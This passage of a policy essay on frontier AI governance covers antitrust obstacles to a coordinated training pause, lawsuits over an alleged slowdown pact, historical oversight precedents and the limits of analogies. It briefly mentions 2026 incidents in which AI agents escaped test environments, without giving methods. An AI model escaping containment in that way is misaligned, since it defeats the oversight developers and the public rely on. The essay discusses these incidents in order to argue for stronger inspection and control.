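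The Guild's boycott became a standard example of a per se offence. In 1985 the Supreme Court narrowed the per se rule, which now applies mainly to boycotts by companies that have market power or control something their rivals need. The rule would probably still cover the Guild's boycott.

Safety is also hard to use as a defence under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Only benefits to competition count, such as a better product or better-informed customers. Judges may not decide that an industry would be safer with less competition, because Congress has already decided that question.

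### Four laboratories agree to pause

Suppose four laboratories earn 80% of the revenue from frontier models. They sign a contract not to train any model with more than 10^27 FLOP for six months, while researchers work on a dangerous ability that one of them has found. A fifth laboratory refuses to join.

Under the per se rule, a customer who sued would have to show that the four compete, that they made an agreement, and that it limited output. The contract proves most of this. The judge would not listen to evidence that the pause had prevented a disaster. If 20 million subscribers each lost $2 a month because better models arrived late, the damages would be:

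20,000,000 × $2 × 6 = $240 million

The law triples this to $720 million, and a court could make any one of the laboratories pay the whole sum.

The four would ask for the rule of reason instead. They could say that they had not limited sales of any existing model, and that judges have no experience of such agreements, which has sometimes persuaded courts not to apply the per se rule. If they succeeded, the case would go in this order:

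1. The customers show that the pause harmed competition in a particular market. The 80% share helps them, but the laboratories would try to widen the market by counting freely available models from China.
2. The laboratories show a benefit to competition. They might argue that customers can't judge for themselves whether a model is safe, and will buy more if they trust the industry. Saving the lives of people who never use AI might not count.
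3. The customers show that a milder agreement would have brought the same benefit. The laboratories could have shared their test results, for example, or paused only the kind of training that produced the dangerous ability.
4. The judge weighs what is left.

The laboratories might pass this test, especially if their pause was short and ended once they had fixed a specific problem. But the court case could take years.

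The most thorough study of the problem is *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), by Nicholas Felstead, a lawyer at the Center for Law & AI Risk. It examines four versions of a pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. In each version, a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers stop work on similar models, and they resume once they meet certain safety thresholds.

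| Version | What the laboratories do | Felstead's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides alone, under public pressure | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They sign a contract with each other to test, notify and pause | Considerable risk of per se illegality |
| Mutual auditor | Each signs separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause when one model fails | Still risky, but with an arguable case for the rule of reason |
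| Legal requirement | They obey a law that orders the pause | No violation |

The kind of private pause that is safest under competition law is also the weakest. More than 1,200 AI workers acknowledged in their July statement that laboratories face "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Felstead (2026) notes that firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause work, but would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement and what its terms were.

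The fifth laboratory makes things worse. It could train through the pause and take the others' customers. The four might then tell cloud companies that they would lose business if they rented chips to it. This would be the AI version of a red card, and it would be much harder to defend than the pause itself. (The brands in the Bangladesh Accord boycotted unsafe suppliers, not their own competitors.)

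Felstead doesn't cite the Guild case in his paper or his two Lawfare articles, so the comparison rests on legal doctrine. A boycott and a limit on output are different offences, but in both, courts are reluctant to let competitors justify restraining a market by arguing that competition is doing harm.

### A code of ethics for AI engineers

*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, a proposal published by the Institute for Law and AI, would have the AI profession set standards instead of the companies. It notes that doctors, lawyers and engineers have professional standards that limit competition somewhat. The Supreme Court has sometimes judged such standards under the rule of reason when it might have condemned similar rules in another trade. To have a chance of being judged this way, a standard must come from a professional body, must not directly affect prices or output, and must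 correct a market failure, such as clients' inability to judge a professional's work.

A body like the American Medical Association could therefore forbid its members to build unsafe AI. The paper claims only that there is a "colorable argument", meaning a legally plausible one, for applying the rule of reason. It doesn't predict that the code would survive that test.

The condition on output looks the hardest to meet. A rule that engineers must test a model in a certain way might qualify, but a rule against training large models would limit output almost as directly as a contract between their employers to do the same. AI researchers also don't need a licence to work, as doctors do, so a company could hire people who had never joined the association.

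### Amodei's request

Amodei raised the legal problem in his essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that it would help if the government mediated, or at least enabled, discussions between laboratories about slowing down. To do that, it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The waiver would let rivals discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). If it covered only the discussions, any resulting agreement would remain open to legal challenge.

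OpenAI didn't think it needed a waiver. Altman said two days later that the company would not wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They accuse the companies of agreeing to slow improvements to their competing products, and want triple damages and a court order to stop. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the case rests on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also use his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies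 knew they were taking a legal risk. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

The suit may fail because the public statements are vague. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators concerns inspection, and companies can agree that the industry should slow down without agreeing on how much or when. OpenAI did pause some training in August, but its own break-in could explain that. Still, the case shows why a company's lawyers might advise against even asking for permission, if the request can later be used as evidence of guilt.

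### Would an exemption shelter a cartel?

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He argued that the regulations would keep newcomers out and the exemption would let existing companies stop competing. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver".

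*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) more bluntly calls the request a ruse, and *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that pacing would greatly benefit established companies such as Anthropic.

This depends on whom the agreement covers. If only the leading laboratories pause, their smaller rivals get time to catch up, which a cartel would be unlikely to want. But the leaders would save billions of dollars on training while still selling their existing models. If a law also stopped smaller companies from passing the threshold, the leaders would keep their position too.

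Companies have used safety as a pretext for blocking competitors before. In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring learned that a private fire-safety association was about to approve plastic pipes. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against approval at its annual meeting, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel-pipe makers could be liable under antitrust law. A committee of AI companies that decided which models were too dangerous could vote against a competitor in the same way, and outsiders would find it hard to check its technical reasons.

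The antitrust objection to sharing information is much weaker. If one laboratory tells another how its agents escaped from a test environment, customers lose nothing. The antitrust agencies said in 2014 that companies could generally share information about cyber threats, and a 2015 law exempts such sharing from antitrust law. Several antitrust experts cited the agencies' position when replying to Amodei.

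### Guidance or a new law

Antitrust specialists mostly seem to want something less than an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby that published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), asked its panel of experts in November how the law should treat a joint slowdown. Most who replied opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One wanted the government to regulate AI in advance instead, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentives to protect the public. The Chamber didn't say how many people answered, so the replies are informed opinions but weak evidence of what specialists in general think.

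The government could issue guidance quickly. A company can ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue over a proposed agreement. The department and the FTC could also replace their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. Ferguson voted against the withdrawal (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*), so he may be willing to write new ones. The two agencies have since opened a public inquiry on the subject.

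The usual protections fit this industry poorly. The old guidelines, for example, presumed that a research partnership was lawful if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. With roughly five frontier developers, a partnership of two would leave three others, but a pause by four would leave only one. Guidance also doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, so it would not have prevented the September lawsuit.

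Congress could give firmer protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts judge joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, are time-limited and are open to review. This would answer some of the cartel objection, since a general slowdown would not qualify. The Defense Production Act already lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives them a defence against antitrust suits. This would be the quickest legal route to a real pause, but the president would have to want one. Trump used the word "HOAX" to describe the idea of AI destroying humanity.

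A law that ordered developers to stop at a given threshold would remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Legal backing also matters for the standards authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning, which is modelled on FINRA. FINRA fines stockbrokers much as the Guild fined dressmakers, but it can do so lawfully because a federal law provides for it. The AI companies have no such law. They can probably publish standards and certify auditors without one, but agreeing to punish a laboratory that ignored the standards would be much riskier.

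## What the precedents share and where they differ from AI

The Fashion Originators' Guild could punish shops without any legal right to, whereas IAEA inspectors have a legal right to enter a nuclear plant but can't punish anyone. Such differences matter a lot to whether oversight works, and they are easier to see with all seven cases side by side.

| Case | Who owned the technology | Physical thing to control | How visible the harm was | Who checked | Who could punish | What stayed secret |
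|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | The US government | Uranium, plutonium and the plants that made them | Hidden until Hiroshima | The Army | The Army and the courts | Nearly everything |
| IAEA safeguards | Governments and power companies | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Hidden until a country tests a bomb | International inspectors | The UN Security Council | Plant designs and detailed inspection results |
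| Reactor licensing | Utilities | Reactors and their fuel | Accidents are rare but hard to hide | The NRC | The NRC | Security plans and some commercial designs |
| INPO | Utilities | The same reactors | Mainly insiders see the near misses | INPO staff and engineers from other utilities | The NRC, the insurer and fellow executives | Grades and reports |
| Car safety | Carmakers, then drivers | Each car | Deaths every day, one or two at a time | Makers, then NHTSA | NHTSA, courts and buyers | What makers knew about defects |
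| Clothing factories | Factory owners | Buildings and wiring | Collapses are obvious, harassment isn't | Private auditors, later the Accord's engineers | Brands, and unions through arbitration | Audit reports, but not the Accord's findings |
| Fashion Originators' Guild | Dressmakers | Dresses | Copies hung in shops | The Guild's shoppers and tribunals | The Guild, until the Supreme Court stopped it | Very little |
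| Frontier AI | Private companies | Chips and data centres, but not copies of weights | Break-ins become public, failures inside a laboratory often don't | Developers, auditors they choose and a few government testers | The European Commission, some states, the courts, and Washington unpredictably | Weights, training methods and many test results |

Private inspectors did best when someone outside could penalize bad results. INPO was backed by the NRC and an insurer, and the Bangladesh Accord's engineers were backed by the brands' boycott and the unions' right to arbitration. Ordinary factory auditors were backed only by the brand, which often wanted to keep buying from the factory. The rival Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety complicates this pattern, since it reported similar repairs without a binding contract. The power to punish is also not enough by itself, since the NRC had all the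 power it needed at Davis-Besse but gave the plant more time.

Companies may ask for a regulator they know to be weak. Michael Hiltzik, a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, recalls that Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran a cryptocurrency exchange, asked Congress in 2022 to put the Commodity Futures Trading Commission in charge of his industry. That agency was underfunded and overworked, while the obvious alternative, the Securities and Exchange Commission, was well funded and sceptical of crypto. Hiltzik is similarly suspicious of OpenAI's wish to make CAISI the main AI regulator, since nearly every AI company belongs to a standards consortium run by CAISI's parent institute. Academic institutions belong to it too, so membership is weak evidence of capture. Still, any proposal for an AI regulator should specify its budget.

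Inspectors also tended to find only what their instructions covered. Iraq's secret enrichment work, the columns at Rana Plaza and the boiler at Multifabs were all on sites that inspectors visited, but nobody had asked the inspectors to check them. A dangerous tendency in an AI model is harder to find than physical evidence like this, so AI inspectors' instructions will matter even more.

Secrecy often shielded the people in charge more effectively than it kept information from rivals. Congress knew less about the Manhattan Project than Moscow did. *We've Been Here Before*, by Aidinoff and Kaiser, describes how officials later used the classification rules against critics. The FBI and a congressional committee smeared the Federation of Atomic Scientists with leaks and hearings, and the government often cited national security to withhold information from accused scientists' lawyers. INPO's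 confidential reviews are the best argument for secrecy.

Frontier AI resembles cars in its ownership and the nuclear industry in its small number of developers. It differs most from both in the physical object that someone could control. Plutonium and cars are themselves dangerous, whereas chips are only the means of making and running a model. A government that controls chips therefore has a lot of influence over training, but much less once copies of the weights are in circulation.

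### How long the rules took

Hiltzik also claims more broadly that government regulation "almost always comes well after" the harms of a new technology have become clear. In California, gold miners washed away hillsides with jets of water, and a court stopped them only in 1884, 12 years after Mark Twain described the ruined slopes in a book. Congress created the SEC in 1934, five years after the stock market crash. Doctors identified black lung, a disease of coal miners, by the mid-1800s, but federal oversight of coal dust began only in 1969.

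The seven precedents give a more mixed answer.

| Case | Triggering event | Binding rule | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Hiroshima, August 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 | 1 year |
| International control | Hiroshima, August 1945 | Non-Proliferation Treaty in force, March 1970 | 24½ years |
| Reactor licensing | No accident | Atomic Energy Act, 1954 | The rule came first |
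| INPO | Three Mile Island, March 1979 | NRC training rule that accepts INPO's accreditation, 1993 | 14 years (INPO itself took nine months) |
| Car safety | Nader's book, November 1965 | Safety Act, September 1966 | 10 months |
| Clothing factories | Rana Plaza, April 2013 | Bangladesh Accord, May 2013 | About 3 weeks |
| Fashion Originators' Guild | The Guild's founding, 1932 | Supreme Court ruling, 1941, under laws of 1890 and 1914 | 9 years, but the laws came first |
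| Frontier AI | Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | No federal law by early December 2026 | Nearly 5 months so far |

Cars and clothing fit Hiltzik's claim, but reactor licensing doesn't, because Congress passed the licensing law 25 years before Three Mile Island. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 followed Hiroshima, but Congress wrote it largely to protect an American monopoly, so it is weak evidence for or against the claim. AI is also a partial exception, because California's transparency law and the EU's duties for general-purpose models were in force before the Hugging Face break-in, though the European Commission couldn't fine anyone until the following month.

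These intervals depend heavily on the starting date. Car safety law took ten months from Nader's book but 67 years from the first recorded death of an American pedestrian hit by a car, in 1899. The Accord took three weeks from Rana Plaza but nearly 20 years from the sweatshop reports of the mid-1990s. Hiltzik chooses starting dates inconsistently. He counts from when doctors identified the disease for black lung, but from the crash for the SEC, although investors had been losing money to fraud for decades. He also lists only cases in which the government was late.

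His claim is probably a good rule of thumb for products that companies can sell without permission. It works less well where companies first need something from the government. In 1954 the government owned the reactor fuel and most of the knowledge, so it could set terms before utilities entered the industry. Having an existing regulator also helps. The NRC ordered changes at every American reactor within months of Three Mile Island, whereas Congress had to create a car safety agency, and the agency's first standards took effect only in 1968.

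Genetic engineering is a better counterexample than any of the seven. By 1974 biologists had learned to move genes between organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA, and some worried about creating a microbe that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. Although nobody had been hurt, the biologist Paul Berg and his colleagues published a letter asking other scientists to pause certain experiments, and Vermeer reports that laboratories everywhere complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules. In June 1976 the American government issued guidelines for the researchers it funded.

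Aidinoff and Kaiser point out that the story didn't end at Asilomar, though people usually tell it as one about scientists governing themselves. On the evening the federal guidelines came out, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, held a public hearing. A board of local people then met twice a week through the autumn, while the city council threatened to ban the research. In February 1977 the council unanimously passed a law stricter than the federal guidelines, which included regular inspections of laboratories. Cambridge still became such a large centre of biotechnology that people nicknamed it "Genetown".

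### When nobody can repair the harm

Waiting for a disaster is a poor policy if the disaster might be permanent. Suppose a technology has a 1% chance each year of causing one, and good rules would remove that risk. A delay of ten months, as with cars, adds a risk of about 0.8%. A delay of 24½ years, as with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, adds:

1 − 0.99^24.5 ≈ 22%

The 1% is only illustrative, and no rule removes a risk completely. But the calculation makes the usual pattern look better than it is in one respect, because it assumes that the period being counted starts at a harmless moment, whereas in the clothing case it started when the building collapsed.

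Lawmakers would therefore have to act on smaller warnings, and the record on those is poor. A valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in 1977, but that warning didn't prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, and General Motors took about a decade to act on its faulty ignition switches. The best exception is Iraq, where inspectors found a nuclear weapons programme in 1991, before the country had a bomb. The IAEA responded with a tougher inspection agreement, though that took six years. The Hugging Face break-in was also a smaller warning, and companies have since done more about it than Congress has.

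Policy can also rest on a prediction. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that evidence for policy includes theory and scientific reasoning as well as harm that has already happened. The biologists of 1974 had little besides theory and reasoning to go on. Nobody knows whether their rules prevented an accident, and sceptics can reasonably argue that there may have been nothing to prevent. The federal government relaxed the guidelines within a few years, as experiments turned out to be safer than people had feared. A country that is too cautious loses some time but can relax its rules later, whereas it can't reverse an engineered pandemic.

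The main risk of acting early is writing the wrong rule. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* gives two examples. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" above a fixed speed, but the threshold became outdated as the technology advanced. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit, but it had no provision for a Soviet system that could put them in space without technically placing them in orbit. An early AI law would need a quick way to change its definitions, because passing another act of Congress, the usual way, could easily take longer than a generation of models lasts.

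### Forty-three works on the nuclear comparison

A few researchers have studied the comparisons themselves. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched three academic databases and the web for works in English that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She included works that were mainly about AI risks or governance, engaged with a particular nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations. She left out those that only proposed extending existing treaties to military uses of AI. She sorted the remaining 43 works into four groups by subject: the early years of a technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation.

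Her main finding is that most critics address only one use of the analogy, which is to argue for copying the IAEA. They say AI is too different from nuclear weapons for that, but many of the authors she reviewed used the analogy for other purposes.

Some researchers borrowed concepts from earlier cases. A group led by Stafford combined a model of an arms race with a model of companies racing for a patent, and found that spending on safety can increase the total danger, because developers who feel safer may release immature systems sooner. Others looked for mistakes to avoid. Toby Ord concluded from the Soviet spying at Los Alamos that developers can't leave safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, because ideas would leak even under wartime security and rivals would be too close behind to leave much time. Others used the Acheson-Lilienthal Report to show that serious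 people had once considered giving up national control of a technology, which makes similar ideas for AI easier to discuss.

None of these uses requires AI to be much like a bomb. Ord's argument depends only on the presence of spies and competitors. Hatz adds that a mismatch can also be useful. If researchers find that a nuclear policy worked because of something AI lacks, they have learned what an AI policy would have to replace.

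This is a good defence of the literature, but the review can't show that the analogy leads to better policy. Hatz recorded how authors used it, and nobody has tested whether their recommendations work. Her selection rules also favoured people who thought nuclear history worth studying in detail, so it isn't surprising that they found it useful. She is most cautious about timing. Early works covered the 1940s, and later ones moved on to the IAEA and arms treaties as AI advanced. She suggests that the most relevant period might change faster than researchers can publish.

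### When the RAND study would copy each model

Vermeer's 2024 study for RAND, an American research organisation, used several technologies instead of one. He compared AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption products and genetic engineering, because influential people already wanted to copy the rules for each and because the four differ so much. He drew out three themes:

- **Norms.** Rules last when the people who build and use a technology broadly agree on what they are for. Agreement on encryption broke down between the US government and industry, and the controls failed with it.
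- **Physical and non-physical assets.** Governments can count and guard material much more easily than knowledge or software. American export controls never stopped the spread of encryption methods, and constitutional protection of free speech made it doubtful whether the government could restrict them at all.
- **Public-private partnership.** Companies and researchers usually know the technology best, but they need a trusted body to bring them together, as the National Academy of Sciences did before Asilomar.

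He suggests that an international system like the nuclear one might suit AI that could do broad harm, is expensive to build and depends on equipment that others can monitor, provided that governments agree on the danger. AI that poses little risk could have rules like the Internet's, which engineers mostly write through open standards bodies, while the government funds research and protects privacy. For AI that is cheap to build but dangerous, he prefers the approach used in genetic engineering. He warns against tight controls on software because they could damage the economy without stopping anyone.

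The themes hold up fairly well in cases that Vermeer didn't study. Engineers in Bangladesh could inspect columns and wiring, while auditors kept missing harassment, which leaves nothing to measure. INPO was a partnership in practice, though it and the NRC were careful to stay separate.

His conditions are harder to apply to AI, because one system can meet different conditions at different times. A model that only five companies can afford to train today fits the nuclear conditions. Within several years, as training methods improve, many more organisations may be able to train an equivalent model, which would then fit the conditions for genetic engineering. A government would need both forms of governance, and would have to know roughly when a dangerous ability was about to move from the first to the second.

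The genetic engineering model is also weakest where Vermeer wants to use it, because it relies on agreement among researchers, which one person can ignore. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited as embryos. He had broken Chinese regulations and later went to prison for three years, but other researchers had known about his work and hadn't stopped him. If a single group could start an epidemic with a cheap AI model, agreement among everyone else wouldn't help much.

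Vermeer wrote that scenarios of AI catastrophe lacked the detail that had made nuclear war frightening enough to produce agreement. The break-ins of 2026 have since revealed some details of how AI agents escape, though none came close to a catastrophe. Vermeer also noted that many signers of a 2023 call to pause AI development ignored it. More than 1,200 AI workers have since asked for the means to slow down together, which suggests that agreement is growing, at least among employees.

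### The trouble with analogies

In an argument by analogy, two things are alike in some known ways and one has a further feature, so the other probably has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from 1785, when the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These similarities were real but had little bearing on whether anything lived there.

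The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 that the features shared in an analogy must help to cause the inferred feature. Adding similarities that don't do this doesn't strengthen the argument. Her rule is too strict for mathematics, which doesn't deal in causes, but it works well for policy. Nuclear reactors and frontier AI models are both expensive, powerful and frightening, but these similarities don't explain why Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors can do their job. The inspectors rely on known materials, published limits and the power to close a plant.

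The other problem is choosing which analogy to use. The Institute for Law & AI lists 55 ways in which people describe AI, including as a brain, an alien, a tool, a weapon and "autocomplete on steroids". People can pick the one that suits the policy they want, such as the weapon for strict rules or the tool for none. The description also affects the audience. In a 2011 experiment, people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured tougher policing more than people who read about it as a "virus", though most of the second group still preferred policing.

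Describing AI in familiar terms can also lead people to overlook a category of risk. The institute warned that treating AI as a product leads lawmakers to product safety rules, which don't cover risks during development. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during development.

These are good reasons to distrust a single comparison, but giving up comparisons isn't practical. The California report notes that economists, lawyers and public health researchers routinely learn from case studies. Someone who refuses to name a precedent will probably still have one in mind that nobody else can check.

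Aidinoff and Kaiser think commentators rely too much on the Manhattan Project and Asilomar, and they recommend using several cases at once, including how each differs from AI. Using several makes it harder to pick one that suits an argument, as long as the cases are independent. Four of the seven precedents here come from nuclear technology, and INPO and the NRC monitored the same reactors, so agreement among those four should count for less than it seems to. All seven are also famous, so the comparison leaves out forgotten systems of oversight, including any that quietly worked.

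Another reply is to borrow functions instead of whole institutions. In 2023, Microsoft invited experts on bodies such as the IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization to a workshop. Its *Global Governance* (2024) concluded that asking what jobs need doing was more useful than asking which institution suits AI best, and it listed four jobs: managing the gravest risks, setting common standards, building scientific agreement, and widening access to the technology. This approach is sensible, because a country can copy the IAEA's counting of nuclear material without its voting rules. But it also makes it easy to leave out unpleasant functions such as punishing companies that break the rules, which often made the other functions work in the seven cases. None of the four jobs explicitly includes such punishment, although *Global Governance* says elsewhere that consistent enforcement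 is critical.

### "AI needs an inspectorate"

A comparison is weak if it relies on one case and one similarity. For example, supporters of AI inspections might argue that frontier AI needs inspectors because it is dangerous, like nuclear reactors, which have resident inspectors. An opponent can just as easily reply that auditors visited the garment factories in Rana Plaza and the building still collapsed.

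Inspection mostly worked in these cases when inspectors could observe something closely tied to the danger, when the company couldn't choose its inspector, and when somebody acted on the report. The Accord's engineers had all three conditions. The auditors at Rana Plaza weren't competent to judge the building, and their customers could easily have hired someone else. In North Korea the IAEA had good evidence, but governments didn't stop the programme. Davis-Besse is the exception that should worry supporters of inspection, because the NRC's inspectors had every advantage and still missed the hole in the reactor's lid.

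Frontier AI only partly meets these conditions. Inspectors can check how a developer secures its models, but they can't reliably tell what a model might do outside the tests. Under the White House Accord, each company picks its own auditor, and no American agency has a clearly established power to stop a training run.

A narrower version of the original claim is still defensible. Developers of the most capable models should have inspectors they don't choose, who examine containment, security and incident records and report to a body that can halt the work. It doesn't follow that an inspector could certify a model as safe. Opponents could still argue, for example, that containment failures will stay minor or that inspectors would leak trade secrets. Evidence could settle either point, but not whether AI is more like a reactor or a clothing factory.
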